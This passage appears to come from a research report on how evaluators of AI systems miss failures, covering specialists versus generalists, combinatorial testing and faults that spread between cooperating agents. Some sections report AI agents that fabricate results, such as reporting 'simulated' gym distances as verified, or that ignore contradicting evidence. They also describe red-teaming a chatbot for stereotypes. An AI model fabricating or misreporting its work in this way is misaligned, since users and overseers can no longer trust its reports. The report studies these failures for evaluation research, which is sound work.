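The weaker judge missed more than 90% of the failures. The stronger judge caught most of them, but when it was also given the policy, it marked almost every episode as a failure, including 40 of the 55 that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The labels are also imperfect. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, agreed on 84% of episodes before they discussed their differences.

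In 11 of the labelled episodes the agent made a change it should not have, such as cancelling a reservation against the policy. The conversations often ended politely, and GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy and none with it. The simple rule caught all 11, but this was almost guaranteed because Im identified these cases partly by the same fact that the rule checks. To use the rule, a company would first have to specify which requests should lead to a change.

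### Four causes of a miss

An evaluator may miss a failure because they weren't paying attention, didn't know enough to recognize it, had no criterion that covered it, or never saw the evidence. These causes need different remedies. A second evaluator with the same training, instructions and materials reliably helps only with inattention.

Inattention means overlooking a failure despite having everything needed to notice it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text-labelling study from outside AI evaluation, provides an example. Annotators labelled more than 10,000 pieces of text by what each revealed about its speaker. For eight of the nine labels, over 90% of the labels they applied were correct, but they often found only about half of the texts that deserved a label. They overlooked, for example, an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which should have been labelled "vegetarian".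 Another annotator could easily have caught it. If two people each overlook half of the cases and their lapses are independent, together they will overlook a quarter.

Running the same AI judge again is much less useful. Im's judge mostly missed the same failures each time, changing its verdict between runs in only 1.8% of episodes. Counting an episode as failed if either run failed it would therefore have raised the judge's 8% detection probability by at most about four percentage points.

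Gaps in an evaluator's knowledge can be less obvious than the pharmacist's inability to read a translated answer. *JuICE* (2026), a study of how well AI judges detect cultural errors, describes a story set in Indonesia in which jasmine is a pleasant city smell. Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. Any number of evaluators who don't know this will pass the story, so catching the error takes an evaluator with different knowledge.

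Better instructions can only slightly reduce what a single evaluator misses. *JuICE* gave Google's Gemma 4 model definitions and examples of each kind of cultural and linguistic error. The model then found 39% of the errors, up from 34%, but only 52% of its flags were correct, down from 60%. The paper argues that a prompt can help a model apply cultural knowledge it already has but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

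When a criterion is missing, the evaluator has no reason to look for a failure, or nowhere to record it. The judge's rubric in Zhang and colleagues' study had three headings, and half of the 30 recurring faults they confirmed were in areas that none of the headings covered, including safety. Another copy of the judge would have had the same headings. Cecil and Freedman told their first checkers that verifying references was not part of the task, so adding more checkers with those instructions would not have been a reliable way to find false references. Changing the instructions is usually cheaper than hiring another evaluator, but a narrow list can draw attention away from everything else. Gemma 4 found fewer errors in four of the five subtler categories when its examples covered only factual mistakes and mechanical language errors.

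People who work without a fixed list are a partial exception, because each has their own idea of what counts as a problem. Hertzum and Jacobsen name vague criteria as one cause of the evaluator effect. A second person may report real problems that the first did not think worth mentioning, but may also report things that are not problems, like the 23 entries that Sauro and colleagues removed.

The last cause is evidence that the evaluator never saw. Four people who watch the same recordings cannot observe a problem that none of the recorded users ran into. An AI judge that looks only at outcomes, like one of those tested in *trajectory-judge* (2026), can miss a faulty step that leaves the final answer looking normal. Evaluators who gather their own evidence see more between them, but their lists of problems overlap less. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reports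 a median agreement of 27% across 33 results, compared with 59% for the nine in which the evaluators had watched the same users. In an extreme case, four teams that tested a calendar program separately in 1998 found 162 problems, but all four reported only one of them.

Missing evidence can cause false alarms too. For some of Im's agents, a second AI model served as a safeguard and had to approve each change to the database. To save space, the software gave this model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, an order's status appeared at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times, mainly because it could not confirm that status. Adding another reviewing model with the same shortened messages would not have supplied the missing status.

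Evaluators can often find out why a judge missed a failure by supplying one piece of missing information at a time. In Im's main experiment, the software had shortened 57 of the 120 labelled conversations before the judge read them, which might have explained the forbidden changes it missed. But GPT-4.1 mini still passed ten of the 11 changes when given the complete conversations, and all 11 when also given the policy. So neither the missing text nor the missing policy was the main reason for those misses, and only using a more capable model made much difference.

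Some misses have two causes, and removing only one is not enough. A customer of the coffee agent might mention a dairy allergy and then confirm an order that already contains milk. To catch the mistake, the judge has to compare what the customer said with what is in the cart, and its rubric needs a heading for safety. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the effect of adding headings alone, but they expect it would let the judge label such failures correctly when it notices them, while recovering few of those that depend on comparing several turns of a conversation.

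## Do specialists find failures that generalists miss?

When an evaluator misses a failure for lack of knowledge, the obvious remedy is to bring in someone who has that knowledge. A hospital can ask a pharmacist to check drug advice, and a company can hire Indonesian readers before it launches a product in Indonesia. Specialists are scarcer and usually more expensive than generalists, so it matters how much they add.

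A specialist may differ from a generalist in how many real failures they find, which ones they find, and how many false alarms they raise. Suppose a set of AI answers contains 20 failures. A specialist reports 12 problems, of which 10 are real. A generalist reports 18, of which 9 are real, including 4 that the specialist missed. The generalist looks better if we count reports, even though the two found almost the same number of real failures. A panel of both would find 14 failures, but someone would also have to check and discard 11 false alarms. Few studies measure all three differences, so readers can mistake a result about one for a result about another.

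### Three doctors and 70 drug questions

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors with different levels of experience checked the same answers to 70 questions about medicines. Doctors and medical students had sent the questions to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany in 2023, and all but two concerned individual patients. Each question had one answer from the centre's physicians and one from ChatGPT 3.5, a chatbot far weaker than current ones. For each answer, the evaluators recorded whether they had found any factual errors.

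| Evaluator | Professional experience | ChatGPT answers flagged | Physicians' answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| Advanced | 4 years | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Expert | 23 years | 39 of 70 (55.7%) | 12 of 70 (17.1%) |

Krichevsky and colleagues conclude that the detection rates reflected the evaluators' expertise, since the expert flagged the most answers. But the beginner flagged nine more ChatGPT answers than the advanced evaluator, so the number flagged did not rise steadily with experience. With one person at each level, the effects of experience can't be separated from individual habits. Years of practice are also a crude measure of relevant knowledge. The beginner was training in clinical toxicology and internal medicine, while the advanced evaluator was training only in the latter.

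Nobody established which answers contained errors, so the numbers don't show which evaluator was right. If the expert was right about every ChatGPT answer, the beginner missed at least 7 wrong answers and the advanced evaluator at least 16. If the beginner was right, at least 7 of the expert's flags were false alarms. The expert also flagged three times as many of the physicians' answers as the beginner did, which may reflect a stricter standard as well as greater knowledge. The evaluators' comments show that they sometimes counted missing information as an error, and someone who does this more often will flag more answers without necessarily knowing more.

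The three doctors also flagged different answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.486, below the study's threshold of 0.667 for sufficient agreement. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some disagreement was inevitable because the doctors flagged different numbers of answers. But if the expert had flagged every answer that either of the others flagged, the totals in the table imply that alpha would have been at least 0.56. The less experienced doctors must therefore have flagged some answers that the expert passed. These could be errors the expert missed or false alarms, and an independent check would be needed to distinguish them.

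Expertise made almost no difference to which source the evaluators preferred overall. All three evaluators preferred the physicians' answer in at least 68 of the 70 cases, so a hospital that only wanted to know which source was better could have asked any of them. However, their preferences may have been biased, because they could tell which answers came from ChatGPT almost every time without being told.

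### What a list of known problems adds

Unlike the Hannover study, Nielsen's study of the telephone banking dialogue scored evaluators against a list of known problems. It compared people without usability training, usability specialists, and "double experts", who were usability specialists also experienced with the kind of interface they were evaluating. The specialists did better than the non-specialists, and the double experts did better still.

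This is stronger evidence that expertise improves detection. But Nielsen compiled the list, so evaluators with similar training may have found it easier to match. The double experts' lead still suggests that knowing how to evaluate and knowing the kind of system are separate skills, and that each helps. A cardiologist who reviews a chatbot knows the medicine but may know little about how chatbots tend to fail.

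Some problems were hard to find even with a method designed to reveal them. The evaluators worked from general usability principles and found those about user errors and exiting an unwanted state harder to apply than the rest. Nielsen recommends additional measures to find such problems.

### What scientists notice about their own papers

People know few subjects better than their own published research. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge an AI system's answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current systems, but the study also shows what the scientists noticed and overlooked.

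In the first part, two scientists wrote 68 questions and commented on the answers. They and a model developer then gave the problems short labels. The scientists and the developer shared 20 of the 49 labels, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. The scientists focused more on scholarly quality and whether an answer would mislead a reader, and the developer on how well the system extracted information and handled different formats. One answer described how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using it in the field. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information, while the scientist also noticed an error about the order of the tests.

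These labels show differences in what the scientists and the developer regard as important, but they aren't a count of the failures each would find alone. The developer worked partly from the scientists' written comments, and a few labels, such as "accurate" and "no issues", did not describe errors.

In the second part, ten other scientists each asked 12 questions about three of their papers. They first commented freely on the answers. All ten found answers that misinterpreted a paper, and eight found answers that missed its main point. A reader from outside the field would probably have missed some of these mistakes. When one scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, the system's answer was that it modifies light through several processes, including reflection, refraction and absorption. This sounds technical and stays on the subject of optics, but the scientist objected that the device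 works by diffraction, not by those processes.

Yet only one of the ten noticed that the system had invented details of citations, and only by chance, after seeing mistakes in their own name. The scientists then reviewed the answers again with a checklist of specific kinds of error. This time at least five noticed invented citation details, and the paper's table lists eight. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers a second time, since everyone had first reviewed them without the checklist.

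Many of the errors that the scientists overlooked took little scientific knowledge to catch. In the first part of the study, the system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and a "table 19" in a paper with four tables. A careful generalist could find such errors by opening the paper, and a simple program could find many of them by looking up the references. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not include non-specialists, so they could not measure how many of the scientists' other findings a generalist would have made.

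### The case for generalists

Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, reported in 2024 that generalists made models fail most often, while experts produced the most harmful failures. The result comes from a vendor and concerns models that are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how often either group would succeed today. But the pattern is plausible, and it shows why success rate is a poor measure of coverage.

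A fair comparison of testers would group their successes into distinct failure modes and weight each mode by severity. A tester who makes a model insult users in fifty slightly different ways may have found only one failure mode. Another who obtains one set of accurate instructions for causing serious harm has also found one, but it deserves a much larger weight. The second tester may have covered more of what matters despite having a lower success rate.

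Generalists may also find failures that specialists have no reason to look for. The developer's 14 additional labels are weak evidence of this, although a developer is a specialist in AI systems who is an outsider to the scientific field. Most evaluators are specialists in some respects and generalists in others. Knowing that someone is an expert is therefore of little use to an organiser who doesn't know which failures that person's expertise helps them recognise.

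### Specialists as the standard of comparison

Researchers often use specialists' verdicts as the correct answers when they score other evaluators, but this works less well when the specialists disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI model flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts to judge which flags were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, which usually means a chance-corrected score between 0 and 0.4.

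The AI auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the answers. If one urologist accepts 60 of the auditor's 100 flags and another accepts 30, the same output contains 40 false alarms by the first urologist's standard and 70 by the second's. Readers cannot see this dependence when a report describes its reference only as "a specialist".

Specialists can disagree without any of them being wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues separate questions with a definite answer, such as whether a note kept an emergency instruction, from questions of judgement, such as whether a note is complete enough, where clinicians can defend different answers. For questions with a definite answer, researchers should settle the disagreement and score everyone against the result. For questions of judgement, they should keep the range of views and report where an AI judge falls within it. Combining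 the two kinds in one agreement figure would make it impossible to tell mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion.

### Language and culture

Knowing a language and the place where people speak it is also a form of expertise, even without a formal credential. *JuICE* tested this with 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two AI judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, separately marked errors in each response. Native speakers then reviewed the marked errors, and the dataset includes only the 7,470 that every reviewer accepted.

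The AI judges resemble very well-read generalists, and by two measures they did better than the local annotators. Responses were in English or the local language, and in six of the seven combinations of country and language, both judges marked more errors than the local annotators did. In the Bengali responses, the annotators marked an average of 2.9 errors per response, while GPT-5.1 marked 6.6 and Gemini 3 Pro marked 9.5. Depending on the country and language, reviewers agreed with 84% to 93% of the errors that the AI judges had marked, and with 64% to 87% of those that a fellow native speaker had marked.

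The native speakers' advantage was in the kind of errors they found. *JuICE* calls errors "thin" if they are plain mistakes of fact or language, and "thick" if recognising them requires understanding tone, associations or context. Thick errors made up 46.5% of what native speakers found, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.1 and 39.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini marked about twice as many errors in total as the native speakers did, so it may have found at least as many thick ones.

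Stronger evidence comes from a later test of ten AI models on only the errors that native speakers had found. No model caught more than 48% of them. One response suggested that some Korean bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. Garlic bread in Korea is often sweet, so the response passed an automated comparison with that documented custom. Korean annotators rejected it because no such desserts exist there.

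On the full dataset, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked matched a listed error. The 46% figure may be too low, because some of the other passages may contain real errors that nobody had listed. Missing cultural context was especially hard to detect. The six best judges caught between 19% and 31% of these omissions, compared with 36% to 72% of plain language errors.

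The native speakers also missed errors. They confirmed most of the errors that the AI judges had marked, including many that they had apparently not marked themselves. Like the scientists who overlooked invented citations, they could recognise more errors than they noticed unaided. In Bengali, where plain language mistakes were common, only 36.1% of the errors that people found were thick, compared with 69.7% in American English. The study suggests that these mistakes may have distracted people from thick errors, but the Bengali and American English responses also differed in the errors they contained.

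Native speakers do not necessarily represent their whole country. Eight of the ten Korean annotators were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men. An older Korean or a Bangladeshi woman might have noticed other problems. Requiring every reviewer to accept an error also removes some of the most specialised findings, because a reviewer without the relevant experience can veto an error that a colleague correctly recognised.

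### Membership of a social group

People from the same country can also see different harms in the same picture. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) created DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings that 637 people in the United States and Britain gave to 1,000 AI-generated images. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and people from 20 to 30 of these groups rated each image.

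They then simulated small safety panels by drawing five ratings of each image from one group, such as South Asian raters, and five from everyone else. A panel flagged an image if its average rating exceeded a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that, in at least half of the runs, the group's panel flagged and the other panel passed.

Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotyping, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the other raters passed. Panels of White raters missed 17 that the other raters flagged. Gender made a smaller difference. Women flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men passed. The differences would probably be smaller for ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images on which earlier evaluators had disagreed.

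The earlier evaluators included five "policy raters" for each image, who had been trained in a previous project to apply written safety guidelines. By majority vote, they passed many of the biased images that the diverse group considered harmful. They did better on violent and sexually explicit images, where the diverse group's view was closer to the guidelines. Training may have narrowed what the policy raters looked for, but Rastogi and colleagues had no information about the raters' backgrounds, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of experience.

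These results are hard to convert into detection probabilities. Whether an image is harmful depends partly on how people react to it, so there is no neutral list of failures for checking whether one group's extra flags are correct. The simulations do show which images raters would flag if a company recruited them from one group rather than another.

Group membership is also a weak guide to what any one person will say. When a Black rater and a White rater judged the same kind of image, the probability that the Black rater would give the higher score for personal harm was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Hiring one person from a group therefore gives an organisation that person's view and only a little information about the group's. On this evidence, an AI model told to answer as a member of the group is no substitute. Giving a small Gemma model a rater's demographic details raised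 the correlation between its ratings and those of real people from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low. Larger models may do better, but the study did not test them.

### Red teaming by the people a stereotype targets

Someone rating an image only has to recognise harm, but a red teamer also has to think of situations that will produce it. Personal experience may help with this too. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard these universities as inferior, and their graduates can face discrimination in hiring, friendship and marriage.

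Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to draw stereotypes about these graduates from a chatbot. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Many based their scenarios on incidents they remembered. One private tutor, for example, used a senior colleague's explanation that parents in a competitive district want tutors from prestigious universities. An outsider could have invented the same scenario but would have had less reason to think of it.

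The participants also objected to answers that may look harmless to other people. The problem they identified most often, 35 times, was an unstated assumption that regional universities or their students are inferior. They also criticized answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it through their own efforts. A reader who shares those assumptions could mistake such an answer for sensible career advice.

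The study had no group of outsiders and the participants judged their own attempts, so the 63% success rate does not show that they were better red teamers than outsiders. There is some support for a difference in judgement, as Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. STAR, a red-teaming project that matched raters to the subject of the conversation, made this kind of comparison possible.

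Personal experience did not always make participants stricter. Some felt hurt by answers that cited statistics but still classified those answers as safe because they were trying to be objective. Others began to wonder whether the stereotypes were true. An evaluator who has heard a prejudice for years may recognise it quickly or may have partly accepted it.

The work also harmed participants in ways that a comparison of detection rates would not show. Their distress rose sharply during the session, and they became more conscious of stigma and less confident that others valued their group. Five reacted so strongly that the researchers recommended follow-up support, even though the team had already excluded seven applicants who seemed at risk of further trauma. Participants' personal self-esteem did not change significantly, and many valued the chance to protect others. Organisations that use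 this kind of expertise have to plan for the harm the work may cause, including by letting people stop without losing their pay, as Kim and colleagues did.

### When depth beats breadth

The invented hospital from the start of the report can show how the choice depends on where failures occur. The pharmacist catches 90% of plain dose errors and an average of 17% of the other three failure modes. The bilingual clinician catches 40% of plain dose errors and an average of 57% of the others. The pharmacist therefore leads by *a* = 0.5 within their field, and the clinician leads by *b* = 0.4 outside it. If *f* is the share of the total severity that comes from plain dose errors, and the other failure modes are equally serious, the pharmacist has the higher coverage when

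*f* > *b* / (*a* + *b*) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

A hospital testing a dose calculator will almost certainly be above that threshold, so it should choose the pharmacist if it can hire only one evaluator. If the hospital is testing an assistant that answers any question a patient asks, it may not know *f* until after the evaluation, and choosing the pharmacist would be a bet that most of the serious failures involve doses.

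A specialist is most useful when other people cannot recognise the failure at all, as with the faulty account of the diffractive optic or the invented Korean desserts. More time and better instructions won't help a generalist much with these, so *a* stays large. Breadth is more useful when the failures are scattered, or when finding them mostly requires someone to look. A checklist that reminds scientists to verify references makes *b* smaller by helping them catch errors outside their usual concerns, and it costs much less than another evaluator.

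The formula compares only what each evaluator finds alone. The Bangladeshi annotators accepted most of the errors that the AI judges had marked in Bengali, so a specialist can also contribute by confirming or rejecting what a generalist reports. Checking reports takes less of the specialist's time than a full search, but it cannot find failures that the generalist did not report. The formula also leaves out false alarms, and counting them could reverse a close result.

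A specialist's advantage in one field also helps less with failures that involve two. For example, the bilingual clinician catches the dose error caused by a mistranslated unit three times as often as the pharmacist does.

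## What happens when failures interact?

A dose error caused by a mistranslated unit is an interacting failure, and such failures arise in at least three ways.

In a joint trigger, two conditions that are harmless separately cause a failure together. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when someone sets it to high power and 20 minutes.

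In propagation, one fault causes another later. The mistranslated unit is an example, because a language error turns a correct dose into an overdose.

Masking occurs when one fault hides another. Suppose the correct dose is 5 millilitres, but the English draft says 1 millilitre and the translation changes this to 1 teaspoon, which is about 5 millilitres. The patient gets the right dose, and a reviewer who reads only the final answer sees nothing wrong. If someone then fixes the translation, patients will receive a fifth of the dose they need.

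### Testing combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing looks for failures triggered by a combination of settings, without trying every combination. Testers list the parameters that might matter and choose a few values for each. Twenty parameters with 10 values each give 10²⁰ combinations, and most budgets allow only a few hundred tests. But every test sets all 20 parameters, so it checks 190 pairs of settings at once.

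A set of tests has *t*-way coverage if, for any *t* parameters, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. Such a set, written as a table, is called a covering array. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small two-way example for a program that must run on two operating systems, two makes of processor and two internet protocols.

| Test | Protocol | Operating system | Processor |
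|---|---|---|---|
| A | IPv6 | Linux | Intel |
| B | IPv4 | Linux | AMD |
| C | IPv6 | Windows | AMD |
| D | IPv4 | Windows | Intel |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairings, so four tests cover every pair, while testing every combination would take eight. The four tests would miss, for example, a failure that occurs only with Windows, an Intel processor and IPv6 together, because none of them includes all three.

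The reduction in tests is much larger for bigger systems. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs. If each parameter has 10 values, there are 19,000 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, so two-way coverage takes at least 100 tests, and one tool achieves it with 180. Four-way coverage would take about 20,000 tests.

The coverage evaluators need depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a real failure. Kuhn and colleagues (2004) report that testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls in the United States, and that the most complex flaw required four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none required more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency,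 calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance.

These records include only failures that someone noticed and traced. A failure that needs seven conditions would be rarer and harder to trace, so it might be missing from them. Even among the recalls, only 109 of 342 had enough detail to count the conditions.

Combinatorial testing did much worse on software that controls trains. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), two-way tests caught an average of 52% of deliberately inserted faults, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests 60%. Inserted faults may differ from those that programmers make. But Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that the method may work less well when software depends on sequences of events, as train control does. AI agents also act over many steps,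 so the warning applies to them.

### Questions that passed every separate test

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how many joint failures separate tests miss. It gave four AI models 1,500 questions about photographs. The photographs were altered in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast), and so was the wording (typing errors, neighbouring keys, characters that scanning software confuses, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters). Each alteration had four strengths, so every question had 20 altered photographs, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. The models gave 2.6 million answers, including those for the unaltered questions.

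The alterations were meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Two annotators checked 300 of the altered wordings and found that all kept their meaning. In one case, the model Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question contained a few scanning errors, but it answered "brown" when both were present.

The table covers only questions on which a model passed the original version and all 40 single-change tests.

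| Model | Questions that passed | Share that failed under some combination | Share of joint tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

The last two columns differ so much because the models failed each affected question on only a few of its combinations, about seven of the 400 for the Qwen models. If all 400 were equally likely in practice, a Qwen model would give a wrong answer about once in 60 attempts on an affected question, and about once in 200 across all the questions that passed. The share of affected questions matters more to a developer who wants to know which questions are safe. That share depends on how many combinations the developer tries. Wan and Wang would have found about three-fifths of the affected Qwen questions if they had used three kinds of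 image change and three kinds of text change instead of five of each.

Single-change tests still found most of the vulnerable questions. Of the 1,072 questions Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in their original form, it failed at least one single-change test on 532. The 400 combinations exposed another 155. A tester with little time should therefore start with single changes.

Random variation explains few of the joint failures. When Wan and Wang reran every test that produced a joint failure in the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests turned into failures. Grading errors may matter more, because a small AI model graded every answer that did not exactly match the reference answer. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 of the more doubtful failures themselves and upheld 57.

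### Which combinations to test first

Running only the 25 strongest of the 400 combinations takes less computation but misses some failures. These 25 pair each kind of image change with each kind of text change at full strength. Of the questions that also passed all 25 tests, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed under some other combination.

This can happen because a stronger change does not include the weaker one. Full-strength typing errors, for example, may fall in different words from mild ones. On the question it answered with "brown", Qwen2.5-VL passed all 25 of the strongest combinations. In a longer set of 100 tests, both changes always had the same strength, and 8.1% and 7.1% of the questions accepted by those tests still failed on other combinations.

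Wan and Wang also compared methods of choosing 25 joint tests per question. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Order of tests | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Two-way covering array | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

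The learned order starts with the combinations that most often made the other three models fail on different photographs. It clearly beat strongest-first testing for the Qwen models, but the gain for BLIP-2 was small enough to be due to chance. It also needs complete results from earlier models, and collecting those from scratch would take hundreds of thousands of model runs, so it suits developers who test successive versions and already have the results.

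Covering arrays did worse than strongest-first testing because of how they spread their tests. Wan and Wang built them from four parameters: the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. Twenty-five tests can cover every pair of values, but they include blur with scanning errors at only one of the 16 combinations of strength. The question about the black object failed at four of those 16. If a tester instead uses two parameters, the altered photograph and the altered wording, two-way coverage requires all 400 combinations. The number of conditions that must combine to cause a failure therefore depends partly on how the tester defines a condition.

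All four models are small, and stronger systems may fail less often. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had 20% to 29% fewer joint failures than one with 8 billion. They also found joint failures in two older commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Two changes can cause a joint failure without affecting each other. Suppose a model scores the right answer 3 points above a wrong one, and an altered photograph and an altered question each reduce that lead by 2. The model passes with either change alone, by 1 point, but fails with both, because 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Simple addition accounted for 83.5% of the roughly 85,000 joint failures that Duan and colleagues could analyse. In the other 16.5%, adding the two effects predicted a right answer, but the model failed. Testers who can see a model's scores could therefore get some warning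 of joint failures by recording how narrowly it passes each single-change test.

Average results are easier to predict than individual failures. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) used tests with one or two changes to predict a model's accuracy under three or four. Across four image tasks and one language task, the error in average accuracy was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs. A developer could use it to estimate how much bad weather reduces a driving system's accuracy, for example, but not to identify the scenes in which the system fails.

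### Faults that spread

An AI agent's early mistake can cause many later ones, because each step builds on earlier results. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied this in 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. For each run, a separate copy of Anthropic's AI model Claude read the full record and noted where the fault behind the failure first entered, how it spread, and whether anything in the record contradicted it.

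In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, faults usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps later, and in one case 126 steps later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults began as wrong decisions and 26% as something an agent had made up.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

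Noticing a problem did not solve it either. An agent, tool or automated check flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same problem returned.

Faulty verification was among the symptoms in 44 runs, but the original faults were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. An evaluator who records only the final symptom would miss these differences, and a detection table based on symptoms would put all 44 runs in one column.

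The study's main weakness is that no person checked a sample of Claude's annotations. The only outside comparison is with human annotators, who had previously marked the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs. The starting point Claude marked was within one step of theirs in 52 runs. Of all 88 runs, Claude's was earlier in 37 and later in 11. The earlier ones are not necessarily disagreements, because Claude looked for the first fault, while the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run.

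All 95 runs had failed, so the sample leaves out runs in which agents noticed contrary evidence and recovered. The percentages show that failed runs often contain useful evidence, but not how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

Mistakes can also shrink as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had models answer in sequence, each seeing the earlier answers. In chains of three, the average score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 for the first model to 0.27 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A reviewer who scored only the last answer could not tell whether an error had started there or carried over from the first.

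### Faults that hide other faults

Wang and colleagues accidentally found an example of masking. In 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators attributed 21 of these 25 failures to a different agent, usually the one that browses the web.

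That agent may have made a real mistake, but a developer who relied on the label could improve the browsing and still get answers that no agent had written. The team found the crashes with a text search of the original records, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgement.

Two faults can also contribute independently to the same failure. Claude identified a second independent fault in 26 of the 95 runs, and in another eight it identified the second fault as a failure of the surrounding software. An evaluator who stops after finding one fault will miss the other, and fixing only one may not stop the run from failing.

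Masking has a more technical meaning in combinatorial testing. In *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021), one combination of settings masks another if every valid test that includes the second also includes the first. Suppose the hospital sends every Portuguese answer through a translation service that drops warnings. No test of the final Portuguese answers can show whether the assistant also leaves warnings out before translation. An evaluator has to read the assistant's answers before they are translated, or ask someone to repair the service and then test again.

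### What falls between specialists

Suppose an AI system has 20 conditions worth testing and four specialists take five each. The 20 conditions form 190 pairs, but only 40 of these fall within a single specialist's area, 10 for each specialist. If the specialists test every pair within their own areas and none across them, they leave the other 150 pairs, or 79%, untested.

Narrower specialties widen the gap. If ten specialists take two conditions each, 180 of the 190 pairs of conditions span two areas. Failures that need three conditions are also harder to assign. With four specialists who take five conditions each, only 40 of the 1,140 possible groups of three fall within one area.

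Most pairs do not cause failures, so the panel would not necessarily miss 79% of joint failures. Specialties also tend to group related conditions, which may be more likely to interact. But even if a pair within one specialty were ten times as likely to cause a failure as a pair that spans two, 27% of the failing pairs would still span two specialties.

If a panel had one specialist testing photographs and another testing wording, both would have approved the 540 questions in Wan and Wang's experiment on which Qwen2.5-VL passed every single-change test. The model failed 155 of those questions under some combination of changes.

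The same gap appears when evaluators examine AI agents one at a time. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-making program in which a director agent has to produce the video and then end the job. A communication setting prevents any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the director cannot end the job and gets stuck in a loop. The director's instructions and the communication setting each look reasonable alone.

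### What an evaluator has to see

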